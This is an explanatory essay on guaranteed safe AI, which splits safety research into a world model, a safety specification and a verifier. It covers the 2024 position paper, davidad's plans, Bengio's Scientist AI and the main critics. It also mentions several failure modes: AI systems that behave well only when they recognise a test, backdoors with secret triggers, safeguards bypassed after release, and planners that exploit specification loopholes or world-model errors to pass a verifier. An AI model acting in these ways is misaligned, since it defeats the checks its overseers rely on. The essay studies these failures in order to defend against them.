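# Guaranteed Safe AI: dividing AI safety research into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier

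## What the three parts are and why the work is divided among them

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers deploy an AI system only with a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour, such as a proven upper limit on the probability that it will cause a particular harm. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that builds the guarantee from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification, taking the world model as given. The paper's first author, David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, also designed a £59 million British research programme around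 this division.

### What testing leaves open

The proposal starts from a weakness of testing. Before releasing a model, developers try it on many inputs and ask red teams to attack it in order to find its faults. If a red team finds a failure, the developers can fix it or stop the release. A clean result is much harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many failures the testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. In the extreme case, an attacker has planted a backdoor, and finding it without the secret trigger is as hard as breaking a cipher.

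Tests can estimate a failure rate, but only for conditions like those tested. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles and its test driver never has to step in. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles. This estimate is rough, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of a clean run. It also stops applying if road conditions change, for example if human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive aggressively around them. Worse, a capable AI system might recognize features that occur only in tests and behave well only when it sees them, in which case more tests of the same kind would not help.

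Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the alternative that bridge builders took. By the figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. With such a theory, an engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before any lorry crosses it. For AI, the theory has to cover the system's surroundings as well as the system itself, so a world model is needed.

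### The definition

One application in the 2024 paper is a system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may synthesise. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that somebody could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The verifier checks, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Without the world model, the verifier could only check relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether the system refuses a particular string of letters. Safety depends on outcomes, such as whether anyone falls ill, and a specification can refer to illness only if the world model has a variable for it.

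Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal version in an appendix. Let A be the set of actions open to the system, S the set of states the world can be in, and O the set of observations the system can receive. Δ(X) means all probability distributions over a set X, and P(X) means all subsets of X. A guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, with these members:

- π is the policy, the rule by which the system chooses actions. It is a function (O × A)* × O → Δ(A): from the history of observations and actions so far, plus the latest observation, to a probability for each possible next action.
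- m is the world model, a function S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). For a given state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.
- ψ is the safety specification, a function Π × M → [0, 1], where Π contains all policies and M all world models. It gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability of harm.
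- V is the verifier for ψ, an algorithm Π × M → P([0, 1]). It computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of values, for instance an interval.

The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in some permissible set. Choosing that set and what ψ measures means deciding how much risk a society will accept, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have people decide this by collective deliberation. They also ask that the world model cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate danger rather than underestimate it. The verifier's result can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges as the computer runs longer. Each part has weaker and stronger versions, many of which meet the definition.

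Nothing in the tuple concerns how anyone trained π, or whether anyone understands it. The policy can be an opaque neural network.

The P in the type of m allows for ignorance. An ordinary probabilistic model returns one distribution, which suits Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller can assign a probability to everything uncertain. Under Knightian uncertainty, no single probability can be assigned. Kolly and Segerie illustrate this with share prices in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that davidad proofread. A standard model gives probabilities for price movements, but nobody can give a well-founded probability for a crash unlike any before it. A credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, is used when a single distribution would imply more knowledge than the modeller has. The guarantee then has to hold for every distribution in the set, including the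 worst. This helps only with dangers that somebody has thought of, as Kolly and Segerie concede, because a possibility that no modeller imagined is missing from every distribution in the set.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, an AI controller runs a large battery that supports a town's electricity supply. The specification requires the chance of an outage to stay below 0.1% per day. In the world model, the chance of a sudden surge in demand during any hour is between 0.1% and 0.3%. The modellers do not specify where in that range it lies, and a range of this kind is called a credal set. The verifier establishes that the controller fails in 1% of surges.

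The worst case uses the top of the range, which gives 0.3% × 1% × 24 hours, or about 0.072% per day. V returns an interval from 0 to 0.072%, which is entirely below the limit, so the controller passes.

If the modellers had extended the range up to 0.5% an hour to be safe, the worst case would have been 0.12% and the same controller would have failed.

Suppose that surges actually occur at 0.6% an hour, because the town has gained many electric cars since the rate was last measured. The daily risk is then about 0.144%. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the town's outages exceed the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for this sort of error after deployment, with a monitor that compares events with the world model and a trustworthy backup system that can take over. In this case the monitor would take a long time to detect the error. Over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks,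 the average number of surges is at most three under the model and six in the real town, but six or more would occur about 8% of the time even if the model were right.

An error in the specification can allow harmful behavior even when the world model and the proof are correct. Suppose the drafters defined an outage as a loss of supply lasting more than five minutes. A controller could then meet the limit by cutting off one district for four minutes whenever a surge threatened. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on checking the plans of language-model agents, reports that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so verification based on them can give false assurance.

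If the verifier is at fault, the certificate is false. For example, the verifier might test a sample of surges, miss a class that causes more failures, and report a failure rate of 1% when the true rate in the model is 3%. The daily risk is then up to 0.216%, even if the surge range and the definition of an outage are correct. Rechecking the mathematics would reveal this mistake, but not the wrong surge rate, which takes measurements on the grid to find, or the bad definition, which takes a conversation with the people who lost power.

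### Where the division came from

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the General Problem Solver, a program Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961, was arguably the first system with separate components for modelling the world, stating the goal and checking the result. They do not claim that the three-part design is new. Their aim was to show that several research agendas had converged. At the Bletchley summit, the AI safety meeting that Britain hosted in 2023, Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark noticed how similar their plans were, and they say this led to the paper.

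A closer precursor is the open agency model, which Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed in a February 2023 post, *The Open Agency Model*. He suggests dividing up work that much of the older writing on AI risk gives to a single agent, which forms goals, makes plans and acts on them inside one opaque process. Human organisations divide work in a similar way when they build a factory or develop a drug. In Drexler's model, some AI models generate many competing plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out limited tasks under a budget and a schedule, with people steering throughout. The division is between roles, so one very capable model could fill several of them.

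davidad took the name and many of the high-level ideas from Drexler, according to Kolly and Segerie, though his own design appeared two months before Drexler's post. In December 2022 davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, separated three activities: learning a world model and people's wishes, planning against them, and acting in real time. He wanted a stopgap, an AI system strong enough to end what he calls the acute risk period, when somebody might build a catastrophic AI, without becoming a catastrophe of its own. The plan rested on four hypotheses.

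The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people and machines can build a world model that is accurate enough for this purpose and that a group of humans can fully understand, as with existing science. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that some list of features, which people can understand and an AI system can feasibly respect, would make existential safety very likely. The list could cover far less than human values as a whole. Kolly and Segerie repeat davidad's comparison with loud music, in which you can protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels without understanding music. The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that a formally verified algorithm could prove tight enough bounds on a trained policy soon enough to matter. AI systems would speed up the search for a proof but could not make a false proof pass.

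These three hypotheses correspond to the world model, the specification and the verifier. The remaining one, the time-bounded optimisation thesis, concerns the policy. davidad expected that developers could train an AI system to work within a time limit and avoid locking in its effects. Kolly and Segerie describe one method, a reward that turns negative if the system continues past its deadline. This gives developers a shutdown timer, which is easier to build than a shutdown button. The 2024 paper still includes the idea as an option. Developers could deploy the system for a fixed period, then switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

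davidad argued that if any of the four hypotheses failed, the failure would be visible before deployment, and the attempt would become "a flop rather than a catastrophe". The reasoning is that the plan deploys nothing without a certificate. If nobody can build an intelligible world model, there is nothing to plan against, and if the model checker finds no bound, the system stays on the shelf. For the verifier this is convincing, since a missing proof is hard to overlook. It is less convincing for the world model. A model can satisfy all its reviewers and still be wrong, as with the battery, and then the process runs smoothly to the end and produces a certificate. The same goes for a list of forbidden effects with one item missing.

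### Reasons to divide the work

Dividing the problem lets outsiders see the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that in other safety-critical industries, a developer has to state every premise behind the claim that a system meets the risk limit, and the regulator can dispute any of them. An engineer who knows the town's grid but nothing about neural networks can object that a surge range of 0.1% to 0.3% is too low for January. Rival companies or governments with little trust in each other could also check a certificate against a specification they had all read. The paper compares this with nuclear treaties, several of which were ratified largely because each side could verify what the others were doing.

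Specialists can also work on the parts at the same time. Kolly and Segerie identify two problems that researchers could start on without waiting for the rest: how to compute with credal sets at scale, and how to find one formal language for many kinds of scientific model. davidad, who wrote much of their annex, expected the components to suit the strengths of different AI companies, so that many could contribute, as countries did with the International Space Station. But the parts are not fully independent, because a specification uses the vocabulary of the world model, and changing the model may break the specification. The 2022 design included a version-control system to keep people's stated preferences consistent with the model as it changed.

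One argument for this approach is that it would cost less after the first system. Thorough testing is expensive and must be repeated for each new model, which tempts developers to test less thoroughly. A good specification and a scalable method of verification would also serve the next system, at a much lower extra cost. This is a forecast, and the initial cost would be large. Kolly and Segerie thought the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year to carry out the 2022 plan.

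Researchers could try to do without a separate world model by extracting an intelligible policy from a trained network and proving properties of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that this would often be harder, because a policy may be more complicated than the world it acts in. For example, the rules of chess are simpler than a strong chess player, and Euclid's axioms are much easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. In 2022, davidad similarly argued that people could throw away whatever they do not understand in a learned world model and probably still have a useful one. He doubted that this would work for policies, since the best play in Go already exceeds human understanding.

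Chess and geometry are easy examples, though, because people wrote their rules and the model can be exact. An epidemic or an electricity market has no such written rules, and a model of one that is simple enough to read may be too crude to rely on. The paper leaves open whether the model or the policy is easier to make intelligible, treating this as an empirical question for each domain. The question is also unsettled for the most capable AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes quantitative assurance as a potentially strong foundation, but one that current methods cannot turn into strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

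### Soares's objection

Under his 2022 post, davidad quoted and answered an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Soares had written it five months before davidad's plan appeared, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022), where he was arguing with an imaginary Eric Drexler about dividing AI into separate services.

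Soares expected such a division to go wrong in one of two ways. Either the services fail to capture whatever makes intelligence powerful and are too weak to matter, or one of them ends up with enough general intelligence to contain the alignment problem, including its hard parts. He saw the plan as an attempt to dodge that problem.

davidad accepted that one component would be that intelligent. It sits in the planning step, he replied, and formal specifications and model checking point it at the right objective. He also accepted the charge of dodging, on one reading of it. If the central problem is to build a system to which humanity would gladly defer for ever, his architecture goes round it, as a compromise for a world with little time and too little theory.

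A commenter in the same thread rejected that reading. They saw the central problem as building a system that gains understanding people do not have, enough for some impressive real-world task, without killing them. They guessed that the system would gain this understanding earlier, while the world model was being built, when no verifier would be checking it. davidad answered that building the world model would mostly consolidate science that people already know, and that the new ingenuity would go into engineering, in the planning step.

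Critics then know where to look for the dangerous component, but the planner is still bound only by a proof about a model. In the battery example, the error in the surge rate was bad luck, and the surges did not depend on which controller was in charge. A powerful planner, however, searches a vast number of policies for one that passes. If a mistake in the world model makes some harmful policy look safe, the search may well find that policy. Another comment under davidad's post, by someone who had discussed the plan with him, describes this as adversarial pressure on the theorem. According to the comment, the hope is that the credal set can be wide enough that, for every harmful policy, at least one of its models shows the harm, yet narrow enough that some useful policy still passes. The commenter reasoned that if such sets exist, there should be a toy example small enough to inspect. Davidad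 apparently agreed and had this on his list of things to demonstrate.

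## The world model and the doubts about building one

A toy example could show that the three parts fit together, but only in an invented world. For a real deployment, somebody has to describe part of the real world accurately enough that a proof about the description also holds, at least approximately, in reality. The main critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can do this for the most serious dangers.

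### What the model has to answer

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to predict what would happen if the AI system produced a given output, with only enough detail to express the specification. The predictions can be ranges, like the surge rate in the battery example, as long as they are narrow enough for the proof to succeed. A coarser description can make verification easier but loses some accuracy. The modellers should also record where each part of the model applies and how sure they are of it, so that people or software can check those conditions while the system runs.

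The 2024 paper sorts approaches into six levels, by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- **Level 0:** There is no world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- **Level 1:** The model is a black-box simulator, such as a neural network that predicts what happens next but that nobody can read.
- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates causal models, which describe with probabilities what causes what. People can test whether it gives enough credence to particular models that scientists have published.
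- **Level 3:** The causal models may still come from machine learning, but human experts have audited them in full.
- **Level 4:** Somebody has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** There is again no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A proof that a program always returns a list in alphabetical order comes close to this, since the order does not depend on the program's surroundings.

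Let X be the set of detailed states, with dynamics f, and A the set of simplified states, with dynamics g. A relation a links each detailed state to the simplified states that describe it. The simplified model is a "sound abstraction" if applying f and then a never yields a simplified state that applying a and then g leaves out. Suppose a simplified model of a battery records its charge only in bands of ten percentage points. If the real battery can fall from 21% to 19% in one step, the model has to allow a move from the 20–30% band to the 10–20% band. Otherwise, a proof based on the model could overstate the battery's remaining charge.

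One system can mix levels. Its designers might model the sensors very rigorously and settle for something weaker for the people who use it.

### Four ways to build one

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists write them for epidemics and particle collisions. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a set of scenarios, each with formal models of the car's other components, nearby road users, the street layout, the time of day and the weather. If the car leaves those scenarios, a backup system takes over.

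Writing a model by hand makes its assumptions easiest to see. The paper puts such models at Level 4 or 5, which seems generous. An epidemic simulator with contact rates taken from surveys belongs at Level 3 by the paper's own definitions, because it is not a verified abstraction of physics. The paper accepts that people may be unable to hand-write models accurate enough for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems.

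A language model could instead write the world model as probabilistic programs, which make random choices, so that many runs give a distribution of outcomes. In a program about an epidemic, one line might draw the number of people each patient meets and the next might draw the chance of infection at each meeting. An epidemiologist could read both lines and object to either. This approach would reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the programs. The main difficulty is likely to be predictive accuracy, because a readable program can still make inaccurate predictions.

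Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes learning the world model from data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes his design, called Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. It is meant to have no goals of its own. Developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

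Scientist AI assigns probabilities to theories using Bayes' rule. The posterior probability of a theory T, given data D, is proportional to P(D | T) × P(T). The first factor measures how well the theory fits the data. The second, the prior, falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If the prior halves with each additional bit, a theory ten bits longer than another that fits equally well is 1,024 times less probable.

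The inference machine then averages over the theories. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and one predicts that an action will certainly cause harm while the other predicts none. Ordinary training may settle on the theory that predicts no harm and report no danger, whereas the average gives a 50% chance of harm. Averaging is still less cautious than requiring a guarantee for every model in a credal set. If the theory that predicts harm has a posterior probability of 0.1%, a guardrail with a 1% limit lets the action through, but requiring a guarantee over a credal set containing that theory would block it.

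Exact Bayesian inference over all theories would take far too much computation, so Bengio's group trains neural networks to approximate it. As of the 2025 paper, researchers had tried these methods only on single-domain theories short enough for a network much smaller than frontier AI systems to write out. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that Bengio has not explicitly defined the scope of the full model, so the model may have to include human social and mental life.

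Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a worry that a commenter raised about davidad's plan, that the AI system could become dangerous while it was still building the world model. Their training process never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They prove that, under stated assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides serious harm, because hiding it would take coordinated errors across many answers. But the guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, which is what one could reasonably believe from the data, rather than to the true state of the world. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it leaves open whether anyone has enough data to model the hazard.

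The most ambitious route to a world model starts from physics. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want drones, chip factories and DNA synthesisers built so that they will not operate without a proof of safety. Because such proofs would have to cover hardware as well as software, Tegmark and Omohundro call for a formal version of the approximations that physicists use, with a bound on the error of each. An engineer could then treat water as a fluid without tracking its molecules, and know the maximum error this introduces. The 2024 paper adds a requirement to the specification that the system stay within the range where current physical theories are known to be accurate.

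If it worked, this would give a Level 4 model, though the computation would be immense. The laws of physics would not be enough on their own. As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that have to be measured, because nobody can deduce them from those laws.

### Modelling people

Many safety questions depend on what people will do. A model that predicted human behaviour accurately would amount to an artificial general intelligence, as the 2024 paper notes, and would probably be unreadable. The paper suggests that the model list possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe for every combination of those behaviours.

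Widening the range of behaviour that a world model allows for protects against more of what can really happen, but leaves fewer useful policies that can pass the verifier. Suppose a self-driving car needs two seconds to get past a pedestrian standing four metres from its path. If the model allows people to move at up to 1.5 metres per second, the pedestrian can cover three metres, and the car may drive on. If it also allows for running at 3 metres per second, the pedestrian can cover six metres, so the car has to slow down. If it allows for someone sprinting out from behind any parked van, the verifier may reject every policy except staying parked.

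The problem is worse for speech, because nobody knows an upper limit on how persuasive it can be. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a set of behaviours that includes everything people might do. If the set includes every possible reaction to a sentence, almost any sentence might lead somebody to hurt someone, so a chatbot could say almost nothing. Justifying a narrower set requires evidence about what people will never do, however cleverly an AI system talks to them. Another comment on the post calls it "risible" to claim that such approximations are feasible without being too wide to prove anything.

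### Proving things without simulating them

In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, davidad said that a world model in his sense could be used to check whether one can prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, even though nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead. He was responding to critics, who often picture a world model as a simulator that someone runs forward to see what happens, and he rejected that picture.

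Omohundro gave a simpler case in an online discussion. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys m d²x/dt² = −kx, where x is its displacement from the centre. A simulator would compute the position moment by moment, but a prover can show that the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the velocity, never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, the mass can never move further than √(2E/k) from the centre.

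For larger systems, davidad mentions assume-guarantee reasoning, in which an engineer proves that each part behaves well as long as its neighbours stay within stated limits, and then proves that the neighbours stay within those limits. The full proof might be too complicated for any person to follow, and neural networks might help to find it, but it would rest on symbolic scientific assumptions that people could audit. He imagines many thousands of scientists doing this with AI assistance. When he spoke, the work was still theoretical, and there was no tool to try.

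This answers the complaint that chaotic systems cannot be simulated for long. But it helps only where somebody can find a quantity like the energy of the spring. Another participant in Omohundro's discussion thought finding one was highly unlikely for complex minds built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, and proposed proving that they stay within constraints.

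### How errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how far errors in the model weaken a valid proof. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, because the model is right at each step with probability at least 1 − ε and these probabilities multiply over the n steps. This requires ε to bound the chance of an error at each step whatever has happened before.

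A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step (ε = 0.001) supports a guarantee of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, over 1,000 steps (n = 1,000). Raising the guarantee to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. These are lower bounds, and the system may do better because many errors in a model are harmless.

The paper does not explain where the ε in that calculation would come from. One could estimate it by testing the model against events. If the model makes no errors in N independent trials, its error rate is below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence, so establishing an ε of 0.00001 takes about 300,000 trials without an error. If each trial is a one-hour step, that is 34 years at one site, or about one year at 34 similar sites. The trials would also have to resemble the deployment, but a planner may well choose actions that nobody took during them. The world model was supposed to overcome this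 weakness of testing.

Modellers can reduce ε by widening the ranges in the model, at the same cost as with the pedestrian.

### The case of the DNA synthesiser

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the approach's two most substantive critics. Both object to the idea of a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof of safety.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. He says that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating it together with a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

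Even with complete rules, a simulation needs data about its starting point. Dickson cites a project in which Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that a proof that DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. He also objects to the division itself, arguing that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time studying the threats directly.

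Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but not the conclusion. He replied that the fundamental laws of physics are complete for everyday purposes. Particle physics and general relativity cover everything outside extreme settings such as black holes, at energies up to 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts. He added that engineers can design new machines to make proofs possible, so they do not have to verify existing ones.

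The point about physics gives his argument little support. Another commenter replied that scientists choose their approximations case by case and rely on measurements, and that nobody has derived the way water freezes from quantum theory alone. Complete laws also would not supply the missing data. The point about design is stronger, but it applies to locks, chips and factories, whose makers control how they start out, and not to the human body, which nobody can redesign to make it easier to verify.

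Martinez Suñe objected to a different part of Dickson's essay, the claim that advocates mostly expect failure rates of 0%. The specification can allow a stated probability of harm. The correction is fair, but proving that a risk is below 1% still requires a world model that estimates the risk accurately.

How much the world model must cover depends on what the synthesiser is meant to guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro write about designs that are provably safe for humans, and the critics are right that this is far beyond current biology. The 2024 paper also mentions a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That requires a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no model of the body. It would not stop a new pathogen missing from the list. By 2026, davidad was recommending the even narrower goal of verifying that an automated factory makes only protective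 equipment, such as masks, rather than trying to prove that a genetic code is harmless.

### Three replies to the doubters

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and give three replies. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This protects against false confidence, at least for the uncertainties that somebody thought to include, but it does not show that any useful guarantee will remain. A model that accurately represents uncertainty about unfamiliar DNA might force the verifier to reject nearly every new sequence, including those for medicines.

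They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for such plans to succeed, they reason, people should be able to model it accurately enough.

But a planner has an easier task than a verifier. It needs only one plan that works, can choose one whose effects are easy to foresee, and can correct course along the way. A poisoner only has to know that arsenic kills, while a regulator approving a new additive for drinking water has to rule out every way it might cause harm, including ways nobody has discovered. The verifier checks one policy at a time, but the world model has to be accurate for whichever policy the planner submits. An AI system may also predict the world using a neural network that nobody can read, which would be a Level 1 model.

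The defender does have one advantage, which is that a verifier can reject every plan that would affect parts of the world nobody understands, and approve only plans whose effects people can bound. The argument from dangerous plans therefore gives some support to narrow uses, such as the mask factory, but much less to a general assistant.

The remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to have a guarantee without a model, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the guarantee is available at all. If he is right, an explicit list of assumptions is still useful to people studying the threats, with or without a proof.

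## The safety specification and the verifier

Even with a trustworthy world model, which modellers could perhaps build for a mask factory, somebody still has to write down which outcomes are acceptable, using only the variables in that model, and somebody has to prove that the AI system keeps to them. Proving became much easier in 2026, at least for software, so writing specifications is now the harder job.

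### Specifications and rewards

Much research on AI safety describes good behaviour with a reward function, which scores an AI system's actions so that the system can learn to get a high total score. A specification can require things that reward functions usually cannot express. For example, it can require that two patients who differ only in name get the same treatment, which involves comparing two runs of the system. It can also refer to what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

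Dalrymple and colleagues accept a reward function as a specification only if it is bounded, because it must be possible, at least in theory, to satisfy a specification completely. A controller can fully satisfy a limit of 0.1% on the daily risk of an outage, but there is always more it could do to make the residents as well off as possible. A powerful optimiser given that second goal would keep trying to raise measured well-being, including by exploiting any flaw in how the drafters measured it.

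This removes only part of the pressure. The controller still has a task, such as running the battery cheaply. If the cheapest policy exploits a loophole in the specification, optimisation will tend to find that policy. The four-minute power cuts in the battery example are one such loophole.

### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by the safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 has no specification. At Level 1, a pool of people judge the system by intuition, and at Level 2, a black-box AI system interprets rules written in ordinary language. Formal language starts at Level 3, where people write rules by hand for limited properties, such as a robot arm staying inside a marked area. A Level 4 specification uses logic at the top level but relies on neural networks to decide, for instance, whether a state of the world counts as an injury. At Level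 5, AI systems write the specification in parts, which people audit. At Level 6, people write comprehensive safety properties by hand, and a Level 7 specification would contain everything people might want in every context.

Engineers routinely write Level 3 specifications for products such as drones and medical devices. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is far harder to formalise, because the harm depends on many facts about the person who follows the advice. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

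A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can formally define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to define. Davidad's 2022 plan did not need Level 7, because its deontic sufficiency hypothesis was that a limited list of features would be enough.

### A formula for harm

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a more ambitious specification. This document was his first thesis for the programme he designed at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In slightly simplified notation, the requirement is:

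E_ω [ ∃v: Harmed(v, W(AI, ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, W(nothing, ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω represents one possible outcome for everything the modellers are unsure of, such as tomorrow's weather. W(AI, ω) is the course of events in the world model when the AI controller is in charge, and W(nothing, ω) is the course of events under the same ω when the controller does nothing. The expression in brackets is 1 if at least one person v is harmed in the first case but not in the second, and 0 otherwise. Its average over ω is therefore the probability of such harm, which must be below 1 in 10,000.

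The formula compares the two courses of events person by person, so a driving system that halved road deaths could still fail if some of the people it killed would otherwise have lived. It also gets harder to satisfy as a system reaches more people. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-billion risk of harm, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is about 0.1%, ten times the limit. However, an accident that injures a million people counts the same as an accident that injures one.

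A lot also depends on what "nothing" means. Suppose it means that the town has no AI controller and its battery stands idle, so that a surge would black out half the town. The controller could then cut off that half without breaching the limit, because the people there would be harmed either way. If "nothing" means that the town keeps its old controller, which would have kept their lights on, the same cut counts as harm.

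The formula also leaves open what Harmed means. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition based on causal models, which also show what would change if somebody set a variable to a different value. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility, meaning what is normal or expected in the situation. An event X = x causes harm if two conditions hold:

- The actual outcome o has a utility below the default.
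- For some alternative x′, X = x rather than x′ is the cause of o rather than a better outcome o′.

Suppose an AI system in a clinic withholds a drug from a patient, who stays ill with a utility of 0.3. The drug would have raised that to 0.9. If patients there normally get the drug, the default utility might be 0.8, and withholding the drug is harm. If the clinic has never had the drug, the default might be 0.3, and the same decision harms nobody. ARIA's formula would count neither case as harm, provided the patient would have stayed just as ill had the system done nothing.

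Choosing the default requires a judgement about what people are owed, which no theorem can supply. A drafter who sets the default low can make nearly any system look harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

### Proxies under pressure

Because harm is hard to define, drafters will often use something easier to measure. For a chatbot that gives advice, they might limit the share of users who later complain. Complaints and harm probably rise and fall together in ordinary use, but a system that searches hard for advice that draws few complaints may settle on advice whose damage takes ten years to appear, or that leaves people unaware of what they lost. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target,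 and it means that stronger planners need more accurate specifications.

Learning the specification from data does not solve this problem. Even with unlimited data on people's choices, several different reward functions usually fit, and the learned function is typically a neural network that nobody can interpret. Another option is a conservative rule, such as a ban on any incentive to influence the outside world. This could be enough for safety but also rule out much harmless and useful behaviour.

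Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. They add that better AI systems will help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree. The reply answers critics who offer a rival method as a way to avoid specifications. However, a mistake in the specification may do more damage when it comes with a guarantee, because the guarantee gives people a reason to stop looking for failures. A company that trains a chatbot on human ratings knows that the ratings are imperfect and keeps looking.

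### What a verifier has to establish

The 2024 paper also ranks verifiers, from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier does | What people know afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative | Nothing quantitative |
| 1–3 | Runs tests: improvised, then standardised, then generated at random from templates | How the system behaved in those tests |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that make the system fail, at Level 5 by looking at its internal states too | Whether that search found a failure |
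| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran for ever | That the search would eventually find any failure |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has covered so far | How much remains unchecked |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure | That the true probability, in the world model, is no higher |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to follow | The same, and why |

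Dalrymple and colleagues argue that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. Below that, nobody can tell whether a search that found nothing covered 99% of the possibilities or almost none of them. Their formal definition of guaranteed safe AI is more lenient because it also allows estimates that only converge in the long run. A system could therefore meet the definition without providing the strong guarantees that the paper mostly argues for.

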